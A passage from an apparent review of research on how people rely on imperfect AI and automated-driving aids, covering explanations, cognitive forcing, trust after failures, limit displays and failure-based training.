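Language models can state their confidence in words as well as numbers, and Li and colleagues note that some give wrong answers with great confidence. There is less evidence on how people respond to doubt expressed in words. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a system, and one by Do and Geyer (2025) in which the way of marking an answer's factuality affected trust. A change in reliance isn't necessarily an improvement, because people who read "I'm not sure" may reject right and wrong answers alike.

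The puzzle experiment also provides evidence about expressing confidence in words, since its labels were Italian phrases for "highly", "moderately" and "slightly confident". The labels had strong effects whether or not they fitted the answer. Fregosi and colleagues chose phrases partly because people interpret the same percentage differently. Even researchers differ, as one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

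Phrases have the same problem, and it is harder to correct. A user can compare "70%" with a record of outcomes, but she can't tell whether "fairly sure" was justified unless the developer has defined it. A small, fixed set of phrases would help, each tied to a rate measured in testing, such as "probably" for answers that were right about seven times in ten. The phrases also have to vary with the risk of error. A notice under every answer warning that the system can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check.

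### Reasons that people do not check

An explanation should let people spot bad reasoning and reject the answer based on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with errors that should have been easy to find. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could find the missing one by comparing the list with the picture.

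In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestion and reasons straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Few people who saw the AI's advice seem to have checked it. The researchers suggest that people form a general impression of the system's competence instead of evaluating each explanation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

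Other studies support this. Fregosi and colleagues, citing Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), use the term "white-box paradox" for explanations that make wrong advice look reliable. They also describe the reverse, in which a poor explanation leads people to reject right advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) found that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), people who knew why an aid might err trusted it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Kim and colleagues interpret the 2003 study more favourably, as evidence that information about an aid's limits helps people avoid both overreliance and underreliance. Both readings are possible if the information restores trust that people lost after seeing an error, which helps when the aid is good and does harm when it is not.

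Null results are also common. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, a bar chart showed how much each fact had contributed to the income prediction. The chart made no visible difference to when people switched, but the evidence is weak because only nine people took part. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made people slightly more confident in their decisions than no advice, but adding explanations did not raise their confidence further.

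Explanations have improved results in some experiments, but perhaps not by helping people catch the system's errors. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether right or wrong. This raised their accuracy because accepting every answer was close to the best strategy.

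The evidence against explanations isn't conclusive. Vasconcelos and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and Fike and colleagues conclude from their review that explanations work mainly when people can interpret them and they bear on the task. Designers should probably favour reasons that take less effort to check than the task takes to do. A radiologist can quickly see that a box surrounds a pacemaker wire, but she can't check a list of 40 weighted image features. Any test of an explanation has to include wrong advice, because persuasive explanations will look good in a trial where the system is nearly always right.

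### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can make reasons harder to skip if people don't examine them by choice. Buçinca and colleagues call such designs cognitive forcing functions and tested three in the meal experiment. One group had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

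On meals where the AI was wrong, the three designs together reduced overreliance in choosing which ingredient to remove. The rate fell from 64% with displays that showed everything at once to 48%. Correct choices on those meals rose from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% people achieved without AI, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

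Averaged over all meals, forcing made almost no difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of meals, so these averages imply that when it was right, people did somewhat worse with forcing (roughly 67%, compared with 72% without). On those rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, forcing is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. For forcing to be worthwhile with an aid that is wrong in one case in ten, accepting a wrong suggestion would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

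Participants in the experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were not significantly lower. The experiment is often cited as showing that people dislike being made to think, which is partly right. The evidence for dislike is mostly that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. They may have liked it less because they had noticed its errors.

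Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 films would add more than eight hours of reading time. A hospital could apply it only to films with low confidence or to bedside films, where most of the errors are. Forcing doesn't work in a driving emergency, because a lane-keeping system can't delay steering while the driver forms an opinion.

The designs may not help everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy mental effort did significantly better on the complete decision, which included choosing a good replacement. Those people and people who enjoy mental effort less improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. A designer should check who benefits but shouldn't assume from this that forcing fails for everyone else.

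Recent work suggests that overreliance remains a problem. Trattner cites a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which AI advice raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. On those figures, advice raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time, so a product team that looks only at the average could miss how often its users follow bad advice.

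### Corrections that a client can see

When the AI catches a person's error, the designer has to decide who sees the correction. Kim and colleagues studied this from the client's side. Their 157 participants planned a semester of courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then fixed the mistake unaided, found it after asking an AI to check the plan, or was interrupted by an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

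When an adviser had made an error, participants trusted that adviser less and were less willing to use them again, even though the error had been corrected. They did not trust the AI more for having caught the error. The loss of trust in the adviser appeared smallest when the AI monitored automatically, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Each participant saw only one short conversation and rated their trust afterwards, so the result doesn't show how people judge an AI that catches many errors over a year. The error was also made by a person, and clients may react differently when they watch a person correct an AI. Still, the result gives professionals a reason to resist systems that expose their mistakes in front of clients. A hospital that wants radiologists to learn from disagreements with the aid might show the disagreements to them privately, before the report is final,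 and keep a record for later review.

### What people keep when the aid is gone

A decision aid can improve a user's decision without teaching them anything. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured these two effects separately in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help and the second with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

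In an experiment with 251 people, an AI's recommendation and explanation improved answers to the second question but not to the third. The same happened in a second experiment, where 268 people used one of the forcing designs from the earlier study, answering first and then seeing the AI's advice. In a third experiment, with 221 people, the AI gave only the explanation. Participants had to work out the answer from it, and they did better on both questions. A repeat with 300 people confirmed this.

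A design that makes people more critical of an AI's advice may still not teach them the subject. Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn by answering first, and they attribute the failure to people not needing to think much about an explanation once they have the answer. They cite a similar finding on navigation by Dey and colleagues, in which a map that showed people their position without turn arrows guided them as well as one with arrows and taught them more about the route.

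For the X-ray aid, this suggests a mode that marks a region and describes it, perhaps as a dense spot with an irregular edge, but gives no verdict. The experiment can't show how safe that would be. Its AI was always right, so participants learned about nutrition but not about the AI's errors. When a description is wrong, a radiologist who reasons carefully from it may reach the wrong conclusion more confidently.

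The test also took place in the same session. Trattner collects several more recent studies that tested people without the aid. High-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one, while students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources (Wiles and colleagues, 2026). However, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that explanations contrasting the right answer with a likely misconception improved later decisions made without the AI.

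These studies measure whether people learned the task. Knowing the task helps a user catch errors, but it is different from knowing where the system goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that they measured how people used confidence scores, not the mental model behind that use, and that people would have to work out the error boundary from the scores on their own. A display that works well could even make them less likely to do so. A radiologist who sees "58%" on every bedside film can reread those films for years without noticing what they have in common, just as a driver who follows arrows may never learn the route.

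A hospital could test whether radiologists have learned to predict the aid's errors. After they have used its confidence scores for a month, the hospital could hide the scores, show each radiologist 20 new films, and ask which ones the aid is likely to get wrong. If they choose no better than chance, they depend on the displayed scores and will have trouble spotting the aid's errors when the scores are missing or miscalibrated.

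## Simulator and test-track studies of drivers

Researchers can't make cars fail on public roads, so they stage failures in driving simulators and on closed test tracks. There they control when the car fails and record where drivers look and what they do. These studies are closer to real driving than studies that use puzzles or photographs, but most give each person less than an hour with the system.

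### What drivers read beforehand

Adaptive cruise control cannot handle every situation, so drivers sometimes have to take over. Beggiato and Krems (2013) used a simulator to test how reading about these limits beforehand affects the way drivers learn them. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Three matched groups of 17 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same system. Before driving, one group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the third read one that added problems that never occurred.

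The participants worked on a visual side task while driving. Beggiato reasoned that drivers who expect trouble will do less of the side task, so their pace on it would indicate whether they expected a problem.

| Description that drivers read | Trust and acceptance over three drives | Attention to possible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Slowed down on the side task before problems arose |
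| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Slowed down only after meeting a problem once |
| With invented problems | Began lower, then rose steadily | Became less alert to the invented problems by the second drive |

The drivers with the idealised description learned from the system's failures. Their mental models moved towards those of the correctly informed group, and on later drives they slowed down on the side task in the right places. But their trust kept falling while the other group's trust rose, although both groups used the same system and their knowledge of it was converging. The difference in trust must come from how each group found out about the failures. A designer who measured only trust would miss what these drivers had learned from the unannounced failures.

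Beggiato concludes that manufacturers should describe possible problems fully, because even exaggerated warnings lowered trust only at first. But drivers had forgotten the invented problems by the second drive. They would presumably forget a real limit just as quickly if they seldom encountered it, as the 15 drivers who read the manual in Beggiato's on-road study did. The thesis therefore recommends periodic reminders on the car's display.

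### Trust after a failure

Three drives in six weeks can show the overall trend in trust, but not how trust changes in the minutes after a failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust eight times in each 15-minute drive. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. They made three trips on a simulated motorway with a Level 3 system and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. The experimenters asked them over an intercom to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

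The first trip was sunny and the system worked well. On the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on how the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 on the first trip to 3.8 on the second. The average number of times drivers took control rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell from 42% to 27%. Because the rain, the drifting and the money all changed together, and everyone made the sunny trip first, these results can't show which change drivers were responding to.

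On the third trip, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the beginning for half of the drivers and near the end for the rest. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. Ebinger and colleagues followed the recovery in the 20 drivers who had early failures. Their trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve, kept rising over the next two ratings, and recovered fully. These drivers watched the road more when the failure began and less as soon as it ended. By the end of the trip, they were watching it about as much as at the start. (The article's conclusion has monitoring decrease after a failure, but the results show an increase.)

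The finding that timing made no difference is uncertain. With 20 drivers in each group, the data are compatible with a late failure lowering trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by up to 12 points less. Even the "early" failure came after half an hour of driving with what participants believed were other versions of the system, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a failure on the day a driver first switches the system on. In another simulator experiment, a critical situation that the car handled badly at the very start of the drive had a lasting negative effect on trust.

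### Calibration or forgetting

Whether fully recovered trust is well calibrated depends on what the drivers had learned since the failure. After the second early swerve, they had about ten minutes of normal driving left. If the car still failed once every 15 minutes on average, about half of them would see no failure in that time. Ten minutes without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than about one every three minutes. A driver whose trust has returned to its starting level is in effect disregarding two serious failures on very little evidence. The delta rule predicts this kind of forgetting.

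Ebinger and colleagues are more positive, and see the quick fall and recovery as a sign that trust follows the system's performance closely over time, which Lee and See treat as a mark of good calibration. This describes the ratings fairly, but drivers need to be watching the road before a swerve, so a drop in trust that comes only after the car has crossed the line is too late to help.

Drivers who had learned from the failures would look up where another was likely, even if they trusted the system elsewhere. The swerves on the third trip had no visible cause, so drivers could learn little about the conditions that led to them. But the early swerves happened at the same two points as two of the milder ones on the previous trip. Comparing how much drivers watched the road near those points on each trip would show whether any of them had remembered. Beggiato's correctly informed drivers did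 something like this when they slowed down on the side task at the right moments while their overall trust was rising. That combination is better evidence of calibration than a trust rating that returns to its old level.

Ebinger and colleagues argue that drivers need help to regain trust after a temporary failure, because they lose the benefits of automation while they hesitate to use it. This is good advice if someone has found and removed the cause, but hesitation protects the driver when the cause is unknown. They also observed that drivers had to pause the video they were watching by hand before or after reacting to a swerve, and suggest that the car pause it automatically. An automatic pause would work only for failures that the car can detect, so a driver could come to rely on it and miss the others.

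### Misses and false alarms at a junction

The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues left open whether false alarms or misses do more harm on the road. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*. Thirty people, almost all students, played a word game while a simulated car drove itself through fog towards a junction. As they approached the junction, a screen showed what the car had detected and advised them to brake or carry on, and they had seven seconds to choose by pressing a key. The advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and each person completed 16 trials.

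| Accuracy of the advice | Advice followed | Trust (1–5) | Self-rated awareness of the situation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| 75% | 76% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.09 | 3.26 |

People could see the junction for themselves, and they made the right choice in 98% of all trials. They seem to have followed the advice when it agreed with what they saw and ignored it otherwise. This would explain why they followed it almost exactly as often as it was right, even if they hadn't calibrated their trust in it. In real traffic, drivers have less time and the hazard is often harder to see, so they can't check the advice as easily by looking.

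The awareness ratings are more worrying. One participant whose system was always right told the researchers that by the last few trials she had virtually stopped observing the road. The experimenters had introduced every trial as a ride with a new system from a different supplier, so that people wouldn't carry experience over from one trial to the next. The experiment therefore can't show how trust changes as errors accumulate, but it suggests that a run of successes can make people careless even about a system they believe to be new.

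Li and colleagues report that trust was significantly higher at junctions where a false alarm was possible (3.57) than at those where a miss was possible (3.46), but the test value they print implies a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference was probably not significant. They also report that people were more aware of the situation at the junctions where a miss was possible, but those junctions had a pedestrian waiting to cross and the others were empty. The group whose system never made a mistake showed the same difference in awareness (2.9 compared with 2.6), so the pedestrian explains it at least as well as the type of error. It is unclear which type of error harms drivers more, so a designer should test both in the intended setting.

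Describing the system's reliability as a chance of failure rather than a chance of success made no significant difference to trust or behaviour. The experiment had ten people for each level of accuracy, so it could have missed a small effect.

### Failures with and without an announcement

Announcing a failure makes it easier to notice, but it can also teach drivers the wrong thing. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent failure with a very noticeable one. In a simulator, 37 people did a word search on paper during three motorway drives in a Level 3 car. On one drive, the turn signals did not appear on the car's displays when it overtook another vehicle. On another, the central screen showed a ransomware message that addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. Nothing failed on the third drive. The car steered and controlled its speed properly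 on all three drives, and never asked anyone to take over.

Six of 32 drivers took over after the silent failure and nine of 33 after the ransomware, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody took over on the drive without a failure. Only one of the six who took over after the silent failure reported noticing the missing turn signals. Payre and colleagues suggest that the others may have reacted to a lack of information about what the car was doing. The ransomware had a clearer effect on the word search, which 24 people resumed afterwards, compared with 32 after the silent failure.

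One driver took over after the ransomware appeared and crashed four seconds later. The others who took over steered less steadily than the automation. Since the car was driving well, leaving it in control would have been safer, but drivers had no way to know this. A message such as "The screen has failed. Steering and braking still work" could have told them, if the car had checked that it was true. This fits a finding from *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), cited by Payre and colleagues, that malfunctions lowered trust when the system gave drivers little information about itself.

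The experiment doesn't show how drivers respond when the steering itself fails silently, which is much more dangerous than a missing turn signal.

Explanations can also be wrong when the car drives well. In a study of 232 people, Kaufman and colleagues found that wrong explanations lowered ratings of identical driving. Whether those people were mistaken depends on how the car produces its explanations. If it labels a cyclist as a parked car because its cameras misread the scene, the driver has good reason to trust its steering less. But if the cameras identified the cyclist correctly and separate software wrote the wrong explanation, the mistake is not evidence about the driving. Designers should therefore generate explanations from the same data the car uses to drive, so that an error in one is a useful warning about the other.

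### Displays that show a limit approaching

A warning that sounds when the system gives up control leaves the driver to work out what went wrong. Several teams have instead tried to show continuously how close a car is to its limits or how uncertain it is. Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed such a display for adaptive cruise control. Beller and colleagues (2013) used a symbol for uncertainty, and Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a bar showing the car's ability to drive itself. Kunze and colleagues (2019) also tested uncertainty displays.

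*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work in which gradual displays, pulsing lights and changing colours led to faster takeovers and helped drivers anticipate when the automation would stop. In a later study by Seppelt and Lee, continuous feedback that included sound gave drivers more accurate mental models of the automation's limits at low speeds, and more time before a collision when they had to brake hard.

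Monsaingeon and colleagues' own display works for limits that the car can calculate in advance. Lane-keeping can steer through a bend only if the sideways acceleration stays below a set limit. That acceleration depends on the car's speed v and the radius r of the bend:

sideways acceleration = v² / r

Suppose the limit on lateral acceleration is 2.8 metres per second squared and the map shows a bend with a radius of 200 metres. The car can take the bend at up to about 85 km/h. If it approaches at 100 km/h, the acceleration would reach 3.9, so the system can calculate before the bend that it will have to hand over the steering.

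As a limit came closer, a yellow cloud appeared on the instrument panel, then grew and turned red when the limit was imminent. A pop-up showed the cause and an instruction, such as to slow down to 85 km/h. When the steering switched off, two descending notes sounded and the steering wheel vibrated. If the speed control switched off too, three notes sounded.

Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator with partial driving automation in three weekly sessions, using either this display or a basic one that showed only whether the automation was on. All had first read a tutorial on the automation's limits. The main test drives lasted 30 minutes and included bends, traffic jams, fog and worn-away lane markings. Four of the 20 events on each drive exceeded those limits.

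Drivers learned about some of the system's limits from the display but not others. On whether the system can handle any bend, drivers with the new display scored 6.2 out of 10, where 10 is fully correct, compared with 4.3 for the others. They also scored higher on whether cruise control can always brake enough for a slower vehicle (3.8 compared with 2.0), but most of them probably still believed that it can, which is dangerous. They knew no more than the others about fog and worn markings. Monsaingeon and colleagues point out that the information stayed on the screen for 20 seconds before bends and eight seconds in traffic jams, but for only three seconds before fog and worn markings. A car can use a map to detect a bend in advance, but its camera detects worn markings only when the car reaches them. This kind of display will therefore help least with the limits that are hardest to predict.

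Knowing more didn't make drivers control the car much better. Those with the new display stayed closer to the centre of the lane in fog (about 0.3 metres away, against 0.4), but they did no better in bends, in traffic jams or on worn markings. Practice helped both groups more than the display did. On roads without markings, drivers in the two groups averaged 1.4 metres from the centre after the steering switched off in the first test drive, and 1.1 metres in the last. Both averages are more than the 0.85 metres at which a car crosses the line, given the lane and car widths assumed earlier.

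The display also took up drivers' attention. Drivers rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60 with it and 16.2 without it. Before bends and worn markings, drivers with the display looked at the instrument panel more than those without it. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the article's text gives 10% of looking time for bends, compared with 2% without the display, while its table gives 42% to 50%, compared with 8% to 9%. If the higher figures are right, drivers with the display spent almost half of their looking time on the panel just before they had to steer. Monsaingeon and colleagues argue that some extra workload may keep drivers alert, which is plausible on an empty road but less so when entering a sharp bend.

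Between the first and last test drives, trust rose by a median of 1 point on a ten-point scale with the new display and 0 with the basic one. The researchers suggest that information about the automation reassures people and could make it more acceptable. But most of the driving after a handover was no better with the new display, so it may have made drivers feel safer than they were. A designer should check whether a limit display improves takeovers, and treat higher trust without that improvement as a warning sign.

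Monsaingeon and colleagues think that the pop-up improved drivers' knowledge and that the cloud, which drivers can notice without looking straight at it, improved steering in fog. One reason is that drivers steered better in fog without looking at the panel more. If they are right, a designer could use colour, sound or vibration to prompt drivers in the moment and save the explanation until the car has parked. However, the experiment didn't test the cloud and the pop-up separately, and sound and vibration could also explain the better steering.

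Limit displays can also become a nuisance. Four in 20 events is a high rate, and a driver who sees a yellow cloud before every fast bend for a year may stop noticing it. But drivers can learn from a gradual display even when nothing fails. A driver who sees the cloud grow in a bend and shrink again learns that the bend was nearly too sharp, which she would not learn from an alarm that sounds only at the limit.

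### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

All of these displays are based on the assumption that a driver who watches the road and knows the system's limits will act in time. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

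Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true share under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. A camera that monitors whether drivers watch the road would have classified all 21 as attentive.

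Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Such an expectation leaves little time to react. Suppose a car travels at 70 km/h and the obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. Hard braking takes about 27 metres, so the car or the driver must start braking within 1.7 seconds. A driver who expects the car to start braking 40 metres from the obstacle waits one second before she can tell that it won't. She then has 0.7 seconds to realise this and press the brake, which is too little time for many people.

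Drivers are often right to wait for the car to act. Researchers at the Safe-D National UTC, a university transportation research centre in the United States, had 36 people ride on a test track in a car that appeared to drive itself. When a box lay in the lane, the car braked or steered around it. Most people glanced at the box and did nothing, and the few who intervened did so safely. Until the car brakes or fails to brake, this situation looks the same from the driver's seat as the one on Victor's track.

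Comparisons with manual driving suggest that assistance delays the driver's response. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), 26 people came upon a stopped car. The risk of a collision was higher with adaptive cruise control than without it, whether or not people already used such systems, and trust had no influence. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than in manual driving and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers responded to hazards in advance when they drove manually.

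Victor's result seems to contradict Beggiato's, where drivers who had read about the limits slowed down on the side task before problems occurred. The results may differ because Beggiato's drivers kept meeting the limits they had read about, whereas Victor's drivers had half an hour in which the system handled everything. By the second drive in Beggiato's experiment, drivers were already forgetting problems they had read about but never met. A manufacturer that relies on instructions should therefore expect them to work best for common limits and worst for rare ones, such as an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes.

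One possible remedy is to show drivers what the car has detected. If the windscreen display outlined every obstacle the car was going to brake for, a driver who saw a stationary car without an outline would know that she had to act. Instead of waiting one second, she would only have to glance in the direction she was already looking. But she would have to notice that an outline was missing, which is harder than noticing an alarm, and after thousands of correctly outlined cars she might stop checking. None of these experiments tested such a display.

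### How far the results carry over to the road

The failure rates in these experiments are far higher than drivers would accept in a car they own. Ebinger's drivers had two serious failures in 15 minutes, Monsaingeon's had four handovers in 30 minutes, and some of Li's participants received advice that was wrong half the time. People who encounter errors this often have a much better chance to learn from them and a stronger reason to watch for the next one, so the studies probably overestimate how quickly ordinary drivers learn. Victor's test-track study, in which one failure followed a long run without errors, is closer to real use, but 30 minutes is still short. In Beggiato's on-road study, drivers' trust in cruise control took about three and a half hours of driving to level off, and habits may keep changing over months of real use.

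Monsaingeon and colleagues also required participants to switch the automation back on as soon as the situation allowed. Real drivers can leave it off for good after a bad experience, so this experiment could not show the hot stove effect. The participants also don't represent all drivers, because Monsaingeon and colleagues chose people with a positive attitude to automation and Ebinger and colleagues chose people who had hardly ever used it.

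Nobody in a simulator expects to be hurt. Ebinger and colleagues tried to create some risk by making pay appear to depend on performance, but losing half a fee is much less frightening than a crash. People on a test track are in a real car, but they may assume the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. This could have made some of Victor's drivers slower to brake than they would be on a motorway. Having seen no failures yet may also have made them more alert than an owner who has seen none in two years, because people in an experiment expect something to happen. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 28% should not be read as an estimate of how often drivers crash in such situations on the road.

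Researchers can make simulated failures realistic by basing them on recordings of real systems. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a team recorded how Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot behaved on a winding country road, including the warnings they gave. The team then used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifts into the oncoming lane in a bend. The simulation reproduces what a driver sees and hears when a real system fails, but not how long the system has worked well beforehand.

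Comparisons between two groups in the same simulator are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because boredom, eye-tracking glasses and the lack of danger affect both groups. A designer can use such a comparison to reject a display that distracts drivers or doesn't improve their takeovers. To find out whether drivers will still remember one of the system's limits when it matters, the designer would have to give them the system for several weeks and then, on a closed track, stage a single failure of a kind they had read about on the first day.

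## Experiments on training people with the system's failures

Users might work with a system for months before they see it fail. Training could show them failures safely, in a simulator or on old cases. Researchers have tested this most directly with decision support for people who supervise technical plants. Seeing failures makes trainees check more, but mostly for the kind of failure they have seen.

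### A wrong diagnosis before the one that matters

A research group in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in a series of experiments. When something breaks, a decision aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only when they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. The software can therefore record which readings an operator checked before accepting the aid's advice.

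Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this system and told them all that the aid could fail. One group also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, and these people checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is five people, too few to show whether seeing failures in training also prevented wrong repairs.

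A larger experiment did find fewer wrong repairs among people who had already seen the aid fail. Reichenbach and colleagues (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, recruited 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All 88 then saw five or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted this final diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%).

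In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure also checked more of the relevant readings (97%, compared with 92% for the others), and the gap did not close as their trust recovered. But the failure came at the start of the same session, so the experiment can't show whether its effect would last for days.

Checking the readings didn't always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A trainer therefore can't rely on a record of which readings trainees opened, and would do better to ask them which reading contradicts the diagnosis.

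A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an imperfect aid replace one's own checks. Training evidently doesn't eliminate such errors, but the fall from 20% to 5%, which so far rests on a difference of seven people, would still be valuable if it held up.

### People learn the failure they have met

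The aid can also fail by raising no alarm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used these misses instead of wrong diagnoses in training. They warned all participants about failures, but for one group the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure people noticed the misses. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first miss.

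| Result in the test (23 people) | Heard a warning only | Also saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second miss | 22% | 18% |

By the second miss, the groups hardly differed, presumably because the untrained group had learned the same lesson from the first. The training helped because people learned it before a real fault went unnoticed.

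When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants accepted it, and the rate was almost the same across groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. In that experiment, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but didn't make them look around more while the aid was silent.

Sauer and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit when they tested 45 people a week after training. Participants who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed a fault. The training had produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the three-hour test.

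Bahner and colleagues see an advantage in people distrusting only the function that failed, because they can keep using the others. But a trainee can't tell a reliable function from one that didn't fail during the lesson. If radiologists train only on films where the X-ray aid left a tumour unmarked, they may search unmarked films more carefully but still accept a box the aid draws around a harmless shadow. Their training should include both missed tumours and false marks, on bedside and ordinary films.

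### Lists of limits and the driver's job

Driver training usually describes system failures instead of staging them. DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), compared this approach, limits-based training, with responsibility-based training. Limits-based training lists situations that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping can't handle. Responsibility-based training tells drivers that the systems are fallible, that they must always pay attention, and that they shouldn't expect the car to avoid a collision for them.

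Knowing a system's limits sometimes helps drivers. DeGuzman describes a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015) in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), people who had received training based on an owner's manual took over faster than owners with six months' experience, and people with neither were slowest.

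Other results are less encouraging. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) explained to drivers how the car's sensors work and how far they reach, but the drivers were no better at deciding when to take over. They probably found it hard to remember and apply the explanation while the traffic was changing. In Victor's test-track experiments, more than a quarter of drivers crashed despite having been told about the system's limits.

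The results are mixed partly because knowing a limit helps a driver only if she remembers it, recognises that the conditions are present, realises that the car won't cope this time, and acts early enough. If she manages each step 80% of the time, she gets through all four only 41% of the time. Drivers also have a lot to remember, as DeGuzman's questionnaire on the two systems had 89 items.

Knowledge may also matter less once people are used to a system. DeGuzman surveyed 262 people who had never used these systems and 102 owners. Among non-users, knowledge predicted trust, and trust predicted how likely they thought they would be to do other things while the system was on. Among owners, trust still predicted this likelihood, but knowledge predicted neither the likelihood nor trust. The evidence about owners' intentions is limited because only 43 of them answered that part of the survey,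 which measured what they expected to do rather than what they did.

An online comparison of training videos found few differences between responsibility-based and limits-based training. DeGuzman then tested both in a simulator that reminded every driver to look at the road. Compared with untrained drivers, those with responsibility-based training took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a side task and took over sooner when a conflict developed. Limits-based training did not have this benefit.

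This suits drivers, who should watch the road whether or not they know which conditions will make the system fail. Drivers may also be better protected by one rule they remember than by 50 they forget. But such a rule can't be enough by itself, because Victor's drivers had also been told that they were responsible. A radiologist, however, needs to know the aid's limits to choose which films to reread.

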